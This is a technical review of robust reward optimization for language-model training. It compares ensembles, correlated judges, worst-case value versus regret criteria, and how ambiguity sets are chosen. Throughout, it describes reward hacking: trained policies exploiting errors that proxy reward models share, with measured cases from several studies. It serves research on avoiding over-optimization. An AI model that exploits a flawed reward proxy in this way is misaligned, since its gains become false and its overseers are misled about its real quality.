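The response on which the members disagreed receives at most 2.2 under these rules. If its true value is also −1, the penalty steers the policy towards an error that no member detected over one that two members did.

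Afrin and Shihab put this in terms of variances. Suppose each member's error is a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u$, all independent with mean zero. For $J$ members,

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. With five members and both parts of variance 1, the error variance is 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the shared part rises to 4, the error variance becomes 4.2, but the disagreement is still 0.8. More members would reduce only the individual part.

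They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the error that all members share. If all members overrate lists by two points, they give the same scores that accurate members would give if lists were two points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

Some guarantees for ensembles assume that the members share no error. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that when a policy is trained on the average of $n$ reward models, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable under the same KL penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their theorem requires independent members whose errors average to zero over possible training runs, and they leave systematic bias to future work. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*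 (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble and also treats each member as an independent estimate of the true reward.

### How much error do the members share?

The evidence suggests that ensemble members share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies exploited every member of an ensemble at once. An assistant trained for helpfulness gave about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers. Averaging did not prevent any of this, because every member scored such outputs highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy far from the training data, and that the members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction there.

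One source of shared error is the language model on which a reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to "what is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma ranked forms of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked forms of "Freedom" highest. The researchers trained more models on identical data and found that the difference persisted. Five Llama-based ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds would probably share this preference and so not disagree about it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, likewise found that model size and the starting model had the most meaningful effect on performance.

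Mixing models from different companies does not reliably solve the problem. The best measurements come from language models that developers prompt to judge answers, a common alternative to trained reward models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation $\rho$ between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

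$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In one study, ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 with one another, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models doubled the number of independent judges it was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three models from different companies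 did better, at 93.3%, so a more diverse panel is not always more accurate.

Optimization can find errors that evaluators share even when they come from different model families. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the average log-probability with which four evaluators from different families answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. This average is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the solution scores lower than one to which all four give 50%. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to produce formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

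Outside evidence worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts used the model as its own evaluator but showed it the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly over long training. Such evidence is harder to get without an answer key. Afrin and Shihab tried two more learned judges, from different model families, as outside measures of quality. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

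## Should the worst case be measured in value or in regret?

The worst-case rules described so far, from KL balls to the minimum of an ensemble, rank policies by their value under the least favourable model. This can lead a decision-maker to ignore good evidence. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one might cure anywhere from 0% to 100%. Doctors could test the new treatment on 1,000 patients and adopt it if it cures more than half. If its true cure rate is slightly below 50%, they may still adopt it by chance, which in the worst case lowers the expected cure rate to about 49.7%. Never adopting the new treatment guarantees 50%. A decision-maker who maximises worst-case value would therefore ignore the trial, even if the new treatment cured all 1,000 patients.

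*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls this criterion ultra-pessimistic because it typically recommends keeping the status quo regardless of the data. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) gives the general reason. A rule that follows the data will sometimes pick an option that is worse than the alternative's guaranteed minimum, so the rule's guaranteed minimum is lower.

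Worst-case regret avoids this. Regret is the shortfall of a decision from the best decision under the same model. If $V_s(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under model $s$, and $\mathcal S$ is the ambiguity set, distributionally robust regret optimization solves

$$\min_a\ \max_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \Big\{\max_b V_s(b)-V_s(a)\Big\}$$

According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026), Leonard Savage introduced the regret criterion in 1951 because Wald's worst-case rule seemed pessimistic. In the treatment example, following the trial has a worst-case regret of about 0.3 percentage points. Never adopting the new treatment has a worst-case regret of 50 points, which occurs if it always works.

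*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the two criteria agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable value is the same under every model, because minimizing the shortfall from a constant is the same as maximizing value. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) shows that if the goal is to raise a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average, then under some sampling schemes every rule has the same worst-case regret, including rules that ignore the data.

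*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) compares the criteria using the example of a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 10. The table shows the order quantity under each approach.

| Approach | Order | Worst-case profit | Worst-case regret |
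|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case value | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

A vendor who maximizes worst-case profit orders fewer newspapers than one who trusts the model, and gains only 0.21 in guaranteed profit. A vendor who minimizes worst-case regret orders more, because an unsold newspaper loses 0.1 while a missed sale loses 1.9. If newspapers cost more to buy, minimizing regret can also lead to a smaller order. Fiechtner and Blanchet warn that minimizing regret should not always replace ordinary optimization. For some smooth problems, both methods give the same decision at every radius, and in general even calculating the worst-case regret of one decision can be computationally intractable.

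Regret has also helped in reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. An adversary that looks for low value could pick a maze where no mouse can reach the cheese, which teaches the mouse nothing, whereas one that looks for high regret moves the cheese somewhere else that the mouse could reach. They prove that a policy close to the lowest worst-case regret cannot lose much reward by making this mistake. However, they assume that training supplies the true reward in the unusual mazes, which a developer with only a proxy does not have.

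### A ball around the scores

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply worst-case regret to a learned reward. Users may value the same response differently, so the ambiguity set contains distributions over reward functions. For each prompt, it includes every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the one that puts all its probability on the reward model's scores. The underlying distance between two reward functions is the sum of the absolute differences in their scores.

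A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, so the set of distributions reduces to a set of score vectors. If $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, the adversary can choose any scores $s_i$ with

$$\sum_i |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta$$

Shifting every user's rewards by the same amounts reaches any of these vectors using exactly that much of the budget, and no other way of moving the averages uses less. The budget $\delta$ is therefore the total error the adversary can distribute among the responses to one prompt. If the policy can choose its probabilities separately for each prompt, the problem can be solved one prompt at a time. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can only approximate these separate solutions.

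Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the policy gives response $i$. Under worst-case value, the adversary spends the whole budget lowering the response that the policy uses most, so the policy's value is

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

Under worst-case regret, the adversary looks for a response that the policy should have used more. Raising the score of response $i$ by $\delta$ increases the regret of not always choosing it by $\delta(1-\pi_i)$, and no other use of the budget increases it more. The worst-case regret is therefore

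$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

The adversary targets responses with high scores and low probabilities. The best policy against it follows a rule that Wang and colleagues call water-filling. Number the responses from the highest score down. Every response other than the first gets probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta}$$

and the first gets whatever is left. The threshold $t$ is the lowest level that satisfies two conditions: the scores' total excess above $t$ is at most $\delta$, and the responses scoring above $t$ fall short of the top score by at most $\delta$ in total. A larger budget lowers the threshold and brings in more responses.

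### Scores of 3, 2 and 1

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 1, and the budget is 2. Let $p$ be the probability of the top response and $1-p$ the probability of the second.

The average score is $2+p$ before the adversary acts. If $p$ is at least one half, the adversary lowers the top response's score by 2, which reduces the average to $2-p$. If $p$ is smaller, it lowers the second response's score instead, which reduces the average to $3p$. The worst-case value is therefore highest at $p=0.5$, where it is 1.5. Using all three responses equally would guarantee only 1.33.

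For worst-case regret, the adversary can raise the top response to 5, in which case the policy averages $2+3p$ and its regret is $3(1-p)$. The adversary can instead raise the second response to 4, in which case the policy averages $4-p$ and its regret is $p$. Both regrets equal 0.75 at $p=0.75$, while raising the third response causes a regret of only 0.25. Giving the third response any probability $q>0$ makes the worst case higher, because one quarter of the first regret plus three quarters of the second is then $0.75+2.5q$, and the larger of the two regrets is at least this weighted average.

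The water-filling rule gives the same result. At a threshold of 1.5, the top two scores exceed the threshold by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the budget of 2, and the second response gets $0.5/2=0.25$.

The next table shows how the two rules divide probability among the three responses as the budget grows.

| Budget | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
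| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.23 |

The worst-case value and worst-case regret rules both use only the top response until the budget exceeds its one-point lead. The value rule then jumps to an even split among the responses it includes, because the scores determine only how many to include. Once the budget exceeds 3, the proxy no longer affects its choice. The regret rule gives more weight to higher-scoring responses at any budget, but the difference shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

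### From the rule to a training bonus

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the rule into a change in the training reward. Minimizing worst-case regret is the same as maximizing

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)$$

Increasing the probability of a response raises the first term in proportion to the response's score. If the response is also the adversary's target, increasing its probability lowers the maximum at rate $\delta$. Training can therefore use the ordinary score plus a bonus of $\delta$ for the targeted response.

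In the example, when the policy always gives the top response, the bonus goes to the second. This raises the second response's reward from 2 to 4, above the top response's 3, so training shifts probability towards it. When the top response has probability 0.75 and the second 0.25, the two are tied as targets for the bonus. If one quarter of the bonus then goes to the top response and three quarters to the second, both have a reward of 3.5, and training stops shifting probability between them.

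Training samples only a few responses, and the true target may not be among them. Wang and colleagues therefore also use a soft version of the rule, which divides the bonus among responses in proportion to $e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$. A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the result closer to the exact rule but makes the estimate noisier.

They add the bonus to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Because any complete response has a tiny probability, they rescale the probabilities to sum to one within each sampled group.

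The standard fixed budget is 40 for a group of 16 responses, or 2.5 points per response. With this rescaling, the budget for all $n$ possible responses would be $2.5n$. If the average response scores less than 2.5 points above the worst one, the exact rule gives a response that scores 5 points above average only three times the average probability. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so the exact policy would mostly write gibberish. The algorithm avoids this by sampling from a language model, so the experiments test a heuristic inspired by the theory rather than the exact rule.

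The best-performing version also lets the budget grow as the policy moves away from the initial model. The reason is a bound on the proxy's average error under the trained policy. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\text{average error}\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{initial model})+\log E_0\big[e^{\lambda\times\text{error}}\big]\Big)$$

where $E_0$ is an average under the initial model. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 10 points on one response in a million and otherwise right. Its average error under the initial model is negligible. A policy that gives this response half the time has an average error of 5 and a KL divergence of 6.2, and the bound with $\lambda=1$ is also about 6.2. The last term depends only on the initial model, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and make the budget rise linearly with KL divergence. In the reported runs, it was ten times a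 running estimate of the divergence. They do not penalize the divergence itself.

### The benchmark

The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained to answer prompts from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters. A larger reward model, the evaluator, stood in for the target. The proxy and the evaluator scored the same response higher in 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and recorded the peak improvement in the evaluator's score over the initial policy.

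| Method | Peak gain | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Mean of the ensemble | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older training method that uses a second network to predict rewards. PPO and plain GRPO both beat worst-case value and the ensembles, although neither had any protection against a faulty proxy here. The ensembles may have scored low partly because their five members were weaker, being small models of other types.

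Switching from value to regret accounts for only part of the gap between 0.79 and 1.43, because the value method used a fixed budget while the best regret method used a growing budget and a soft bonus. Regret without the soft bonus reached 1.17, well above value but below both unprotected methods. The best regret method's lead over GRPO therefore depended on how Wang and colleagues implemented the bonus as well as on the criterion.

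The evaluator never supplied the reward for training the policy, but Wang and colleagues used it to label the 20,000 pairs on which they trained the proxy and to choose settings for the regret method from a grid. The best-performing version alone had 20 combinations of budget growth and temperature. Reporting the peak also assumes that a developer knows when to stop, which requires access to the target.

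An experiment like this compares methods when the target is known exactly, and it is good evidence that this form of worst-case value was too cautious in this setting. It doesn't establish that people would prefer the resulting answers. If the evaluator overrates some kind of response, the proxy has probably learned to do so too, and a policy that exploits the shared error will appear to improve. A result from a single policy of this size is also weak evidence about much larger models, which may exploit different faults in a proxy.

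The results fit the idea that regret helps when the proxy is informative but imperfect. The methods differed more when the proxy lacked the extra training and agreed with the evaluator on 73.6% of pairs, and they gave similar results with a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%.

### When the ranking is right, and when it is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every response correctly, minimizing worst-case regret gives at least as high a true value as maximizing worst-case value with the same budget. This holds even if the proxy's scores are wrong in every other way.

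The proof compares how much probability each policy gives to the top of the ranking. The worst-case-value policy spreads probability equally over some number of top responses. The worst-case-regret policy uses the same number or fewer, with probabilities that never increase down the ranking. For every $j$, the regret policy therefore gives the top $j$ responses at least as much total probability, so any target that decreases down the ranking has at least as high an average under that policy.

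If the true values in the example are 10, 1 and 0 and the budget is 2, the regret rule gets an average value of 7.75 and the value rule gets 5.5, while always choosing the top response gets 10. When the proxy ranks the responses correctly, ordinary optimization of the proxy does at least as well as either rule. The theorem shows that the regret rule loses less value than the value rule when the proxy is good, but it doesn't show that the regret rule protects against a bad proxy.

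Suppose instead that the proxy ranks the worst response first. The scores are still 3, 2 and 1, but the true values are 0, 2 and 1. With a budget of 2, minimizing worst-case regret gives an average true value of 0.5, while maximizing worst-case value gives 1.0, the same as picking a response at random. That budget is too small to cover the true values, which differ from the scores by 3 in total. A budget of 4 covers them, and the averages are then 0.75 for regret and 1.0 for value. Minimizing regret therefore does better than ordinary optimization, which gets 0, but worse than ignoring the proxy. Over-optimization can create this situation by filling the top of the ranking with misjudged responses.

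Wang and colleagues also bound each rule's true regret without assuming a correct ranking. For policies within a fixed distance of the initial model, the bound for worst-case value depends on how much more often the best policy gives some response than that response appears in the reward model's training data. The bound for worst-case regret depends on the difference between the best policy and its plausible rivals, so behaviour they share cancels out, which can make the bound much smaller. However, a rival that often gives a rare response can make it larger.

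### When one outcome is catastrophic

Measured in regret, a missed gain is as bad as an equally large loss. Suppose an assistant can answer a dangerous question or decline, and declining is worth 0 for certain. The proxy scores the answer at 3 but could be off by up to 1,000 in either direction. An assistant that maximizes worst-case value declines, because the answer might be worth −997. An assistant that minimizes worst-case regret also considers the gain of 1,003 it might miss by declining. If it answers with probability $p$, its regret is $997p$ if the answer is worth −997 and $1003(1-p)$ if the answer is worth 1,003. The larger of these is smallest when $p$ is about 0.5, so the assistant answers about half the time.

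The set causes part of the problem by allowing an enormous benefit that nobody expects. If the answer can be worth at most 5, the regrets are $997p$ and $5(1-p)$, and the rule leads to an answer about 0.5% of the time. The developer must therefore put a realistic limit on the benefits as well as the harms. Worst-case value depends only on the harms here, which is an advantage when the benefits are hard to bound.

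Kurtz and van Parys make a related criticism using the problem of where to put a service hub when the distribution of customers is uncertain. Minimizing regret chooses a location with a higher worst-case cost than trusting the forecast does, at every size of error. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that more ambiguity can justify a bolder decision when the possible gain exceeds the possible loss, as it does for the newsvendor. Both points are right for the cases they describe. The newsvendor can reasonably trade missed sales against unsold papers because both are losses of money, but such a trade is much harder to accept when the loss is irreversible.

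Kurtz and van Parys propose comparing a decision's worst-case value with the best achievable worst-case value, and keeping the gap small for every size of error. Applied to scores of 3, 2 and 1 with an unknown budget between 0 and 2, this also gives probabilities of 0.75 for the top response and 0.25 for the second. That policy gives up 0.25 if the proxy is exact and 0.25 if the budget is 2. Always choosing the top response gives up nothing if the proxy is exact and 0.5 if the budget is 2, while an even split between the top two gives up 0.5 if the proxy is exact and nothing if the budget is 2. This measure doesn't count gains that only a favourable error would bring, so an assistant using it would not answer the dangerous question merely because the answer might be worth 1,003.

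Regret also doesn't measure whether a result is harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares performance with two other reference points. Baseline value is the value if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft city after someone replaces it with random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if it falls at least that fraction of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

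In the grid-world example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Suppose a policy has a regret of 5, meaning it falls 5 points short of the best policy. If the best policy is worth 15, this one is worth 10, which is better than the baseline. If the best policy is worth 8, the same regret leaves only 3, a loss of more than 60% of the baseline value.

A decision-maker can use both criteria by rejecting any policy whose worst-case value falls below a floor and then minimizing regret among the rest. With a floor of 0, the assistant must always decline the dangerous question. With a floor of −10, it may answer up to 1% of the time. The floor protects only against outcomes that the ambiguity set contains. With a budget of 2, the answer's value could not fall below 1, and even maximizing worst-case value would mean answering every time.

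## Does choosing the ambiguity set bring the specification problem back?

The guarantees that robust methods offer share one form. Write $V_s(a)$ for the value of option $a$ under model $s$, $\mathcal S$ for the ambiguity set and $s^\ast$ for the true model. Then

$$s^\ast\in\mathcal S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_{s^\ast}(a)\;\ge\;\min_{s\in\mathcal S}V_s(a)$$

If the true model is in the set, the inequality follows from the definition of a minimum. Calculating the worst case more exactly, or training longer against it, provides no evidence that the true model is in the set, so Liu and colleagues state this as an assumption of their theorem. A developer who could not specify the right reward still has to choose a set that contains it.

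A developer who is unsure which ambiguity set is right gains nothing by optimizing for the worst case across several candidates, because that is the same as optimizing for the worst case over their union. Suppose the correlation between proxy and target could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. For any policy that raises the proxy, the worst case is at 0.3, so the developer has simply picked the largest set. Repeating this step eventually produces a set whose worst case rules out every useful action, unless the developer stops earlier for a reason from outside the method. Assigning probabilities to the candidate sets instead brings back a prior, with the usual doubts about priors.

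Robust methods can still be useful despite this regress, but they need an input they cannot produce. How hard that input is to supply depends on what the ambiguity set contains and on its centre, distance measure, size and shape.

### Uncertain data or an uncertain reward

Much of the work applying DRO to language models treats the preference data, not the reward, as uncertain. Sahu and Wells (2025) designed *DRO-REBEL* to keep a model working when its users differ from the people who supplied the training data. Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. The method learns by regression on the difference in reward between the two responses, while an adversary shifts the distribution of examples within a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. It performed well in the worst case on mixtures of preferences absent from training. Sahu and Wells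 also describe earlier methods that guard against a change in the prompts.

Sahu and Wells equate this kind of shift with over-optimization, but protecting against one does not always protect against the other. Suppose 80% of raters want short answers and 20% want detailed ones. Answer A scores 10 with the first group and 2 with the second, while answer B scores 7 with both, so A averages 8.4 and B averages 7. A chi-squared radius above about 0.19 allows the second group's share to exceed 37.5%. A's worst-case average then falls below 7, and the robust choice is B. Choosing B is reasonable if the user population may change.

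Now suppose both groups overrated B because of its confident tone, and its true value is only 4. Every mix of the two groups contains the same mistake, so reweighting them can't expose it. Even when the second group makes up 37.5% of users, A is worth 7 and B is worth 4, so the robust choice, B, is the worse one.

A set of reward functions deals with the second problem directly but leaves the first unsolved, since a correlation between proxy and target measured in one population may not hold in another. The proofs by Sahu and Wells also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which already answers much of the question of what people might want.

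### Centre and distance

In the set of correlated rewards, the reference policy plays much the same role as a centre, because the correlation is an average over that policy's behaviour. In the earlier example of a thousand options, ten of which had very noisy scores, the correlation is 0.58 if the reference policy picks from all of them at random. It rises to 0.71 if the policy never picks the ten noisy options, but the higher figure is no evidence about the proxy's accuracy on those ten, because it leaves them out.

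The choice of distance can decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute errors in the scores for a prompt, largely because they could compute with this measure. For most of the alternatives they consider, the correction to one response depends on the probabilities of all the other responses, and training samples almost none of them. The only alternative that avoids this problem is a limit on the largest single error.

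Every policy has the same worst-case regret whether the total error is limited to 2 or the error on each response is limited to 1. A guarantee for a total error of 2 therefore also holds when every score is off by up to 1, even if those errors add up to more than 2. For example, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the policy that gave the top response 75% of the time and the second 25% has a worst-case regret of 0.75, even if all three scores are off by a point.

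When the criterion is worst-case value, the same switch changes the decision. If every score may be one point too high, every policy's worst-case value drops by one point, so the rule picks the top response, as ordinary optimization does. If the errors may total two points, the rule splits evenly between the top two responses. Few developers have precise enough beliefs about a reward model to choose between these descriptions.

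Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, offer a way to compare distances. They complain that the field optimizes robustness without measuring it, and they propose to measure it by how fast the worst case deteriorates as the set begins to grow. In terms of payoffs, the worst-case sensitivity of an option is

$$\lim_{r\to0}\;\frac{E_{P_0}[f]-\min_{P\in\mathcal P(r)}E_P[f]}{g(r)}$$

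where $P_0$ is the centre, $\mathcal P(r)$ is the set with radius $r$, and $g(r)$ is $\sqrt r$ for KL and chi-squared balls and $r$ for most others. For small sets, DRO then amounts to maximizing the expected payoff minus $g(r)$ times the sensitivity.

For a chi-squared ball, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the payoff. For a total-variation ball, which limits how much probability the adversary can move, it is the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The earlier risky option, which pays 10 with probability 90% and otherwise nothing, has the same average payoff of 9 as an option that pays 13 or 5 with even odds. The first has a standard deviation of 3 and a range of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 4 and a range of 8. The first option therefore ranks higher under a chi-squared ball, and the second ranks higher under a total-variation ball.

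Someone who knows this can choose the distance that penalizes the errors they fear most, but they still have to judge which errors those are.

### How large a set?

A set that covers only sampling noise can shrink as data accumulate. But Sahu and Wells prove that if the set is a ball that must keep containing the distribution that produced the data, the estimation error shrinks in the worst case only like $n^{-1/4}$. Radii that shrink faster can give the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but then the ball may not contain that distribution. Halving the error takes sixteen times as much data at the slower rate and four times as much at the faster one.

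The problem is worse for Wasserstein balls. Fang, Cheng and colleagues report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* that the standard radius shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$ when the outcome has $d > 2$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. Their alternative set limits only how much the average loss of each available decision can rise above its average in the data. Halving its radius takes roughly four times as much data in any number of dimensions, because the set ignores differences between distributions that would not affect any decision.

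None of these rules helps with a biased proxy, whose error does not shrink with more data. For the set of correlated rewards, the choice is the correlation $r$, and a lower $r$ gives a larger set. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They trained a policy at each of nine values, calculated each policy's worst-case return at the $r$ used to train it, and picked the $r$ with the best result. The table gives the true returns, with an asterisk marking the chosen $r$.

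| r | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | −16.31 | −150.2 | 7.79 |
| 0.3 | −750* | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24* |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −13.15 | −95.9 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01* | −51.7 | 0.16 |
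| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.20 | −33.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2* | 0.37 |

Only 13 of these 36 policies did better than the reference policy. The other 23 count as reward hacking under the definition Liu and colleagues use, so the method protected against reward hacking only when $r$ was well chosen. With $r$ chosen by their selection rule, all four policies beat the reference policy. The rule found the best true return in the pandemic and tomato environments, but in the glucose environment it missed a much better policy at $r = 0.8$.

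The rule works, although in theory it should not. For a policy that raises the proxy, a higher $r$ always improves the worst case. With normally distributed scores, the best achievable worst case is 0.11 standard deviations at $r=0.3$, 0.31 at 0.6 and 0.81 at 0.9. A perfect optimizer would therefore always select the highest $r$ on the list, and so the set that relies most on the proxy, whatever the true correlation.

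The search picked lower values of $r$ only because training was imperfect. The reference policy's worst case is exactly 0 at every $r$, but all 36 trained policies had a negative worst case. The rule therefore selected the $r$ at which training had gone least wrong, which mostly meant selecting a policy that avoided situations that are rare under the reference policy. That may be a sensible safeguard, because a policy that often enters rare situations is more likely to exploit an error in the proxy. But the selected $r$ isn't an estimate of the correlation, and better training would push it towards 0.9, which gave a policy worse than the reference in the traffic and tomato environments.

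Choosing a value for the tomato environment also required a judgement that the rule doesn't settle. The published worst case is better at 0.2 than at 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37), but it excludes situations that the reference policy never visits. The policy trained at 0.2 enters these about 200 times as often as the policy trained at 0.4. The better choice is 0.4 only if the reward in such situations could be lower than about −300 standard deviations.

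Liu and colleagues suggest starting from a moderate $r$ when nothing is known, based on results at 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic and tomato environments. In the pandemic and glucose environments, both values gave policies worse than the reference. They also suggest minimizing the worst-case regret over a range of correlations. The range would need an upper limit, because near $r=1$ the best policy maximizes the proxy, and any cautious policy could have very large regret.

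Wang and colleagues use information about the target instead. They propose generating responses to a small pilot set of prompts, scoring the responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and using the difference between the scores as a first guess at the error budget. They also use the stronger model to help choose the other settings.

The discrepancy measures the error that the budget is supposed to bound, so the procedure is not circular. It requires an evaluator much closer to the target than the proxy is, and, as with an ensemble, it misses errors that both models share. A developer with such an evaluator could also train on its scores directly, but that would take many more evaluations. One training run in these experiments scored about 77,000 responses, far more than people could judge carefully, whereas a pilot set of a few hundred is practical. The procedure makes most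 sense with human judges in place of the stronger model, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that version.

### Regions and features

A single budget lets the adversary concentrate all the error where it does the most harm. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the possible outcomes into regions and gives each its own budget, to exclude distributions that are very unlikely given the data.

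Suppose half of an assistant's answers concern programming and half concern medicine. With a single Wasserstein budget of 1, the adversary can lower the programming scores by up to 2 points on average. A developer who trusts the reward model more on programming might split the budget into 0.2 for programming and 0.8 for medicine, so the adversary can lower the scores by at most 0.4 and 1.6 points on average. If the programming scores are in fact a full point too high, the true scores fall outside the set defined by the split budget, though the single budget's set would have included them.

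Papagoudis and Boskos choose their budgets by calculating how often the ambiguity set contains the true distribution when that distribution comes from a given class. This allows a fair comparison of different sets. Using the method for a real decision, however, requires the further assumption that the true distribution belongs to that class.

Choosing features raises the same issue, since linear max-min lost its guarantees when the target used a feature missing from its list. Liu and colleagues didn't try linear max-min in the glucose environment. The simulator offers many health measures, and they say choosing the right combination takes medical knowledge.

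### Almost any penalty is robust to something

A more sceptical objection is that the word "robust" recommends nothing, because someone can describe almost any penalty as protection against some set of rewards. The KL penalty in ordinary language-model training is an example. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the reference policy, $E_0$ for an average under the reference policy and $d$ for the amount by which the proxy overstates the value of each response. Then

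$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\max_{d}\left\{E_\pi[d]\;:\;E_0\!\left[e^{d/\beta}\right]\le1\right\}$$

and the maximum occurs at $d=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The average score minus the KL penalty is therefore exactly the policy's worst-case value over all true rewards that differ from the proxy by some such $d$. Developers who train with this penalty are already doing robust optimization, whether or not they think of it that way.

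Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a faulty proxy but does not correct the proxy. The identity undermines that contrast, since the same penalty also corrects each response's score by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that many other penalties in reinforcement learning can be interpreted similarly. In general, any convex penalty equals a worst case over rewards if each error the adversary chooses carries a suitable penalty instead of being subject to a fixed limit.

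The objection is easiest to see with an arbitrary penalty. A developer who deducts a point for every letter "e" in a response is maximizing the worst case over two possible rewards, the proxy and the proxy minus a point per "e". This is mathematically correct, but it isn't evidence that people dislike the letter.

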